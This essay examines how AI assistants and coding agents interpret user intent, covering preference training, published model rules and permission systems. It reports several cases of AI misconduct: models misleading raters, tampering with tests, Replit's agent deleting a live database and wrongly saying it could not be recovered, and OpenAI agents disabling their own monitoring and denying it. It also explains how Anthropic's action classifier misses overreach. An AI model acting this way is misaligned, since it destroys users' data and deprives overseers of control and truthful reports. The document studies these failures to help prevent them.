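Ouyang and colleagues wanted the model to serve both explicit intentions, such as an instruction to write a story, and implicit ones, such as a wish for a truthful, unbiased reply. Some of these implicit intentions are OpenAI's standards rather than the user's wishes, since someone who asks for a misleading advertisement has no unstated wish for accuracy.

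The guidelines for the final evaluations instructed raters to reward inference in some cases and restraint in others. A helpful reply might involve "Answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it", which is close to what Teitelman wanted from a compiler. But a reply should not invent context. If a user asked for a polite answer to an email, the model should not write that the user was busy this time but free next weekend. The model could make things up if the user asked for a letter to Socrates, because the task implied invention. When an instruction was too confusing, the model should ask for clarification.

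OpenAI also trained and evaluated the model by different standards. It had the contractors put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

### Pleasing the rater

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that raters might misjudge what a user intended. Raters marked the intent as unclear in 7.9 per cent of prompts in one test set, and two raters agreed on which reply was better only about 73 per cent of the time.

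Ranking tends to favour the most common interpretation. Suppose 60 per cent of people who ask for a reply to their landlord want a friendly one, 40 per cent want a firm one, and raters divide the same way. A model that always writes a friendly reply satisfies 60 per cent of raters. A model that writes a friendly reply 60 per cent of the time and a firm one 40 per cent of the time, without knowing which is wanted, satisfies only 52 per cent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Training therefore pushes the model towards always being friendly, much as a simple autocorrect program would always replace "ill" with "I'll".

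The problem is worse when raters cannot tell whether a reply is right. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people a few minutes to judge answers to programming problems and questions about long passages. After training on human feedback, the models were no better at the tasks, but people accepted their wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs.

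Users who rate their own conversations can make the same error. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made ChatGPT flatter people, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users know what they meant better than contractors do, but they may still give a pleasant reply a thumbs-up before they discover that it was bad advice. For similar reasons, preference training also tends to reward answers that look complete over clarifying questions.

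### Three sets of written rules

AI developers now publish documents that describe how their models should interpret requests. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions in a chain of command, with OpenAI's own first, then those of developers who build products on the model, then those of users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that when instructions conflict, the model should follow the "letter and spirit" of those with higher authority.

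The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, OpenAI tells the assistant to consider which of its actions depend heavily on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". In general, the assistant should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the trouble of asking, which resembles Horvitz's calculation. In most cases it should attempt the task and mention what it was unsure about. OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details on their own, as long as they carefully control side effects in the real world.

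Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks its assistant, Claude, to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally". Claude should consider what a person wants right now, the goal behind the request, and any unstated standards. For example, someone who asks for a bakery name would probably welcome several, while someone who asks for a spelling check does not want new paragraphs.

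Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies mainly on judgement. In *Claude's new constitution*, the company argues that a model will handle new situations better if it understands the reasons for a rule. It concedes that specific rules can make a model more predictable and easier to test, and it keeps a few for the most dangerous requests. Shneiderman would probably consider the loss of predictability a serious drawback. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution.

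Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026. The code takes priority over users' preferences and any particular task, according to *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей* (Сизов, 2026). A model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). This rule limits how a model may act on even a good guess about what the user meant, but does not help it make that guess.

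The draft is the least tested of the three documents. *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI* (Tilo, 2026) reports that Microsoft opened the draft to six weeks of public comment and planned to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

### "Fix the failing test" when the test is wrong

Programmers write tests that run part of a program and compare the result with the answer they expect. Suppose an online shop's program correctly adds 20 per cent tax to a £50 item and charges £60, but a test checks for £62 and fails. The shop's owner tells an agent to "fix the failing test".

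The literal reading of the request, to change the test, is correct in this case. But programmers who type those words usually want the agent to repair a fault in the program that the test has exposed. An agent that followed the usual meaning would make the shop charge £62. It could also add a special case that returns £62 for this item alone, which would make the test pass but leave an error in the program that is hard to spot.

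The agent should look for the intended tax rate before it changes anything. If the project's documents give 20 per cent, the test is wrong. If they give no rate, the test could be right, because a £50 item would cost £62 at 24 per cent and the owner may have written the test for a planned tax rise.

None of the three documents settles this exact case, but their rules suggest these responses:

| Document | Rule that applies | Probable response |
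|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Follow the spirit of the request and weigh the harm of a wrong assumption | Correct the test if the documents give the rate, and say so; otherwise ask |
| Anthropic's constitution | Consider the goal behind the request and unstated standards | The same, because the owner wants a shop that charges the right price |
| Microsoft's draft code | Fail the task before working around a rule | If a rule forbids agents to edit tests, leave the test failing and report the problem |

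The Microsoft rule matters most when the agent is right about the tax. An agent that is sure the test is wrong has a good reason to edit it, but a ban on editing tests exists partly because agents can be sure and still be wrong.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created many such conflicts for *ImpossibleBench* by altering tests to contradict the written description of the task. A model could pass only by ignoring the description or tampering with the tests. In one version, based on real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time. Newer models may pass less often, but the result shows how easily a model can treat passing the tests as all the user wants.

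### More literal, then more eager

Developers also publish prompt-writing guides for each new model. Since 2025 these guides have repeatedly warned that the new model interprets requests differently from the last one.

| Model | How its developer described it | What users had to spell out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | More literal than earlier models, which inferred intent more freely | Behaviour that earlier models had supplied unasked |
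| Claude 4 (May 2025) | More precise in following instructions | Any wish for extra features or effort |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Thorough by default when gathering information | When to stop searching, and when to ask |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Inclined to add files and flexibility nobody requested | That it should make only the necessary changes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | More literal than its predecessor | Whether an instruction applies to every item or only one |

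Anthropic's guide to Claude 4 suggested that anyone who wanted an impressive analytics dashboard ask for as many relevant features as possible. Six months later, Anthropic was offering wording to prevent over-engineering. The GPT-5 guide included sample instructions for making the model more or less eager. One was to act on the most reasonable assumption without asking the user to confirm it, and to record it for the user to read afterwards.

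The table mixes literalness, which is how a model interprets an instruction's wording, with eagerness, which is how much work it does beyond the instruction. A model can follow an instruction to use British spelling in every sentence and still create three files that nobody asked for. Users who complain that a model ignores what they say may therefore need a different remedy from those who complain that it does too much.

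These descriptions come from the developers and do not measure how much each model's behavior changed. But they do show that a company that has spent months adjusting its prompts to one model may have to adjust them again for the next. DWIM's users could learn its rules once, because the rules changed slowly.

### Measuring exact obedience and unstated intent

Exact instruction-following is easier to measure than inferring intent. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), known as IFEval, uses about 500 prompts built from 25 kinds of instruction that a program can check, such as writing at least 400 words or using a keyword three times. GPT-4 followed 84 per cent of the individual instructions, but it followed every instruction in only 77 per cent of the prompts.

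Later models did much better on IFEval, partly because developers trained them on similar instructions. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin et al., 2025) tested models on 58 new kinds of instruction and found that those that did well on IFEval often failed. Both tests measure whether a model follows instructions literally, so a reply that meets a 400-word requirement passes that check even if it is useless.

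Measuring whether a model recovers unstated intent is harder, because someone has to know what the user left out. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) listed the requirements for a task and left some of them out of the prompt. The models still met the missing requirements 41 per cent of the time. Prompts with missing requirements were also twice as likely to produce worse results when the model or wording changed, with accuracy sometimes falling by more than 20 per cent.

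This is probably the best evidence that the changes described in the prompting guides matter to users. When a model supplies something unasked, such as a polite tone, users have no reason to request it and may notice that it is missing from their prompt only when a newer model stops supplying it. Adding every requirement to the prompt did not reliably solve the problem, because the models had trouble following long lists and some requirements competed with one another.

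Models also have trouble judging how much help someone wants, as Oh and colleagues found with their simulated users.

### "Do what I mean" as a proposal for AI alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have borrowed Teitelman's phrase for systems far more capable than a spelling corrector. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, described a series of levels in *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, an article on the website Arbital. His example is a powerful system told to cure a patient's cancer:

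1. The system has no model of what people want. Users must examine every plan and reject any that removes the cancer by killing the patient.
2. It has some knowledge of what people care about, so it proposes fewer plans of that kind.
3. It also models what the users believe, and warns them when a plan will have results they do not expect.
4. It models their psychology well enough to infer why they want the patient cured.
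5. It can identify requests that users would withdraw if they knew more.
6. It does what people would ask for if they knew and understood as much as it does.

DWIM was below even the second level. Current assistants have some of the abilities at the third and fourth levels, although not reliably.

Yudkowsky objected to climbing the hierarchy mainly because each level gives the system a more complicated goal, which is harder to train and can go wrong in more ways. An accurate model of someone's mind can also be used to manipulate that person. He suggested using such models to flag doubtful plans, not to produce plans. At the fifth level, he thought the system should normally warn the users rather than act on what it predicts they would have said.

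Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, proposed a simpler standard in *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018). Under this standard, often called intent alignment, an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. An assistant that misreads "clean up my desktop" and deletes the files could still be aligned if it made an honest mistake.

The user still loses the files even if the system was trying to help. Christiano accepted that a system can do great harm while trying to help, and treated competence as a separate problem. It is also hard to establish what a system is trying to do. A model that aims to serve users and one that aims to please raters will give the same reply whenever the rater can judge it correctly, so a developer cannot tell from good ratings alone which one it has trained.

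In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), alignment researcher Seth Herd proposed a safeguard he called "do what I mean and check", under which a highly capable system should work out what its user means and confirm that interpretation with the user before taking any action with large effects. Developers would not have to define human values in advance, and users could correct a misunderstanding with another instruction.

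The check works only if the system recognises that an action needs checking and the user, unlike some of Norman's copier users, reads the plan and understands it well enough to object. Herd has also warned that a system that faithfully serves whoever instructs it could give a few people enormous power.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that inferring intent will be enough. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, he accepts that a model must follow the spirit of its rules for OpenAI's system to work, and that language models are good at this. But he argues that a sufficiently capable system might reason from the spirit of a rule to conclusions its writers would reject. He compares this to Isaac Asimov's stories, in which robots built to protect people conclude that they should guide all of humanity.

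Some critics of Anthropic's approach would therefore give a model fewer values of its own. One commenter on *Claude's new constitution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that a system that only obeys its current instructions has less reason to undermine human control for the sake of a greater good. If it refused to cooperate, that would also be a clear warning that something had gone wrong, whereas a system with complicated values may refuse because its developers trained it to. In practice the warning would be less clear, because even a system that only obeys has to interpret its instructions, and it might appear to refuse when it has misread them.

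## When language-model agents do more than they were asked

A chatbot that misreads a request gives useless advice, but an agent that misreads one may delete files, send messages, change settings or stop other people's programs. Agents often take many steps, each of which relies on the earlier ones, and the user may not look until the end.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works unsupervised for a median of about 45 seconds at a time, according to Anthropic's February 2026 study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. But the longest 0.1% of these stretches lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes in October 2025.

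Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases adapted from the company's incident log. In one, a user typed "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computer cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. DWIM also matched names by similarity, but a wrong match on the cluster could have destroyed a colleague's work.

### The Replit agent and the code freeze

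In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app by describing what he wanted to an agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program or its live data. The agent nevertheless deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 on companies.

Lemkin's instructions were clear. SFist (2025) reports that he had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", and according to SaaStr's own account, he gave it eleven warnings in capital letters.

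It is less clear what the agent inferred. According to Fortune (2025), when Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had panicked after database queries came back empty and had run commands without permission. That reply is weak evidence, because a language model asked to explain a disaster will usually give a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The agent may have taken the empty results for a fault and treated repairing it as part of its job. If so, it inferred too much about what Lemkin would permit, since he had never asked for a repair.

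SaaStr's account also lists a cause unrelated to inference. Replit used one database for both development and live data, so a command that might have been harmless on test records destroyed real ones. Lemkin had assumed the two were separate.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. He tried to recover the data anyway and succeeded. SaaStr describes the agent's statement as deception, but adds that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so ignorance could also explain it. A user who believed the agent might have given up on data that still existed. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement.

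Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". Within days he announced separate databases for development and live data, better rollback, and a planning mode in which the agent could discuss changes but not make them. Replit also gave the agent access to its documentation. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted that planning mode would enforce a code freeze.

Separating the databases was probably the most useful of these changes because an agent without access to the live database cannot delete it, however badly it misunderstands the user. A warning in capital letters, by contrast, is text that a model has to interpret and weigh against everything else in the conversation.

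### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 20 October 2026 OpenAI described two incidents involving agents it used for its own programming. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) explains what each agent misread.

In the first, on 3 October, an agent repairing a testing system switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. Its reason was an earlier instruction not to send messages while it searched the history of Slack, a workplace chat application. That instruction concerned a different task, though the words "do not send messages" could be stretched to cover an alert.

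OpenAI discovered the second incident on 6 October. An agent was moving a program and had to match an existing version, called the reference implementation. It removed the program's monitoring to match that version, then told the user that it had not removed it.

Both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, and both concluded that a routine instruction allowed them to weaken one. In a sense they read the instruction too literally, applying its words to a case its purpose did not cover. They also inferred too much, because nobody had given them permission to change the monitoring.

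OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence in trying to finish the work, but said it had no "satisfying explanation". According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions overzealously or tended to evade monitoring. It had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

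If the agent misread its instructions, clearer ones might help, but they would do little about a tendency to evade monitoring. A misread instruction doesn't easily explain the false denial, although agents can also misreport their work by mistake. OpenAI is developing tests for this tendency. It is also making the monitoring harder to disable, which should help whichever explanation is right.

### Defining and counting overreach

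Anthropic calls an agent "overeager" when it understands the user's goal and tries to help, but takes steps the user would not approve. For example, an agent might find a password meant for another task and use it to get past an error. Anthropic distinguishes this from an honest mistake about what an action will affect, such as deleting a shared resource that the agent mistook for its own. The company documented overeager behaviour in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report released with the model.

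Counting cases of overreach requires judging both how much harm an action did and whether the user asked for it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study that rated both from 0 to 10. On the harm scale, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. The researchers rated sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review.

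Where users approved actions one by one, 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions contained an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that scored at least 7 for harm. In auto mode, where a second model checks the actions instead, the figure was 2.4 per cent. The study included only flagged sessions, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary use. A model did the grading. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

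OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes separate tests for obeying restrictions, for deceiving users and for misbehaving in realistic work environments. The restriction tests check, among other things, whether the model respects warnings and the decisions of an automatic reviewer.

OpenAI reports in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Those flags may cover more than exceeding its scope. Even at half the rate, the number of incidents would not fall if people gave Astra twice as much work.

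The British government's AI Security Institute found a change in the opposite direction. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra took unsanctioned actions in simulated cybersecurity tests more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The institute had turned off the safeguards meant to block such actions, so the result shows what the model attempts rather than what users would normally see. Both findings can be true, because a model may stay within limits in routine programming but ignore them when its task is to break into something.

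One of the agents in OpenAI's October incidents ran on Astra, about a month after the favourable figures appeared. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, covers the models that followed.

### How approval habits change with experience

Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran most commands or changed files, but users could let it proceed without asking. According to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's autonomy study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent.

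Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people who had used it around ten times. This is probably because people who let the agent run have to watch it and step in, while those who approve each step can stop it by saying no. The higher rate suggests that experienced users were still paying attention.

These figures compare people with different amounts of experience and may not show how any one person changes. Users who had bad results early may have left before reaching 750 sessions, which would make the remaining users look more trusting.

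On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification about twice as often as people interrupted it. AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* singles out this finding as surprising. It is encouraging, since earlier chatbots seldom asked questions, but the count does not show whether the agent asked before taking risky steps.

Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of a set of tasks that would each take a person nearly five hours. The estimate is evidence of ability, but it does not show whether the agent would stay within the request throughout such a task. A capable agent can still exceed its request, as Replit's agent did when it deleted a database.

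### Why frequent prompts lose their value

Users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts according to Anthropic's first account of auto mode, and 97 per cent according to its August 2026 report. Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high rate does not by itself prove that users were careless.

An experiment in the August report gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, although approving it was harmless. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

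The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they may have been less careful than programmers whose own files were at risk. Still, a fall from 17 to 5 per cent within a session is hard to attribute to low stakes, because the stakes did not change.

Reading prompts carefully may bring a developer little benefit, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer sees 100 prompts a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous. A dangerous command then appears once every ten working days, and reading every prompt for five seconds takes 83 minutes over that period. A developer who catches 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands will catch one about every 74 working days and approve roughly six others in the meantime.

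Every safe prompt also gives the developer more reason to expect that the next one will be safe, as in the cry-wolf effect.

Many people respond to permission prompts by removing them. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered every program written in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off entirely. A design that asks about everything can therefore leave some users less protected than one that asks less often.

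### Approval levels based on consequences

Claude Code's auto mode, unlike DWIM, sorts actions mainly by what they could damage. The agent can read and search files freely because doing so changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project, because programmers normally keep earlier versions of those files and can undo an edit. A second model, the classifier, reviews most other actions, including commands and anything sent to outside services.

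The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which Anthropic removed so that a persuasive justification could not influence the decision. It treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised unless the user has approved it. "Clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an instruction.

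A fast filter blocks anything doubtful, and a slower check then reconsiders only what the filter blocked. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real commands from its employees and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the needless blocks but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17 per cent miss rate is imprecise because it is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly lie between 9 and 30 per cent.

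In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Deciding whether a vague request covers a destructive command is harder than recognising the command. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a shared program), and the agent might overwrite the project's history to do it.

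Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands from the experiment with testers. It stopped 800 that a person had approved, while people stopped only six that it had allowed. These figures come from Anthropic, which was justifying a new default, and the company still recommends that people personally review the agent's changes to important live systems. Anthropic admitted in an earlier account that switching to auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who already reads every command carefully.

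When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Without that limit, an agent could keep trying variations until the classifier missed one.

### Plans and previews

Users pay more attention to plans than to permission prompts, rejecting 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval and 3 per cent of the prompts. A plan comes before the work begins and lets the user approve or reject many steps at once. It also shows how the agent has interpreted the request, which a single command rarely does.

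People may reject a plan because they prefer another method or have changed their minds, so the gap does not prove that they catch more danger in plans. A sensible plan to tidy a project can still lead to a destructive command that was not in the plan.

A plan protects the user only if the agent cannot act before the user approves it. Lemkin had told Replit's agent to show him changes before making them, but it did not. Replit later released a plan mode that enforces this rule. Sawers (2025) describes it as letting developers discuss features and organise tasks without the agent altering any code or data.

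A preview is useful when it shows the consequences of an action. Programmers can review an edit by comparing the old and new text, but the command `git reset --hard`, which discards unsaved changes to a project, looks the same whether it will destroy a week's work or nothing. Auto mode's classifier now receives a list of the unsaved work before it judges such a command. A person approving the command by hand would need the same information. Anthropic does not report separately how much this improves the decisions.

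Another way to preview a change is to make it on a copy. In *Inside Replit’s Snapshot Engine*, Brewster and Chávez describe a system that copies a project's files almost instantly and keeps successive versions of its database. An agent can experiment in the copy, and the user can discard the result.

### What undo restores and what it leaves

Replit's checkpoints let users reverse an agent's changes, much as UNDO let them reverse DWIM's. Lemkin's recovery shows that such tools can restore a whole database, but one case is not enough to tell how often they work.

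A rollback is cruder than UNDO. According to Replit's documentation, it removes every change after the chosen point, including good ones, though users can roll forward again. The database reverts only if the user chooses to restore it. In a live business, restoring yesterday's database can remove orders that customers placed this morning.

Some consequences lie outside the project altogether. The examples in this table include two actions that auto mode blocked inside Anthropic.

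| Action | What can be put back | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting live records | The records as of the last checkpoint | Loss of entries made since then |
| Publishing a private report on a code-sharing site | The company can take the page down | Copies that other people have made |
| Stopping hundreds of processors that are training models | The jobs can start again | Lost computing time and progress |
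| Emailing customers | The sender can write a correction | Customers have read the first message |
| Switching off security alerts | Staff can switch them on again | Events that nobody saw in the meantime |

Undo also requires someone to notice the error while a good checkpoint still exists. The October agent denied that it had removed the monitoring, and the Replit agent said that recovery was impossible. Either claim could have delayed an undo.

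Monitoring can show people that an agent has done more than they asked, but sometimes too late to prevent it. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on its models, warns that an agent may complete an action before the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping the agent does not reverse what it has already done. OpenAI therefore advises developers to require human approval for consequential actions, which is consistent with Horvitz's thresholds for irreversible ones.

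If agents asked only before such actions, users would see far fewer prompts and might read them more carefully. But Anthropic's testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session. The prompt would therefore also have to make the consequences clear, for example by showing how many customers will receive an email.
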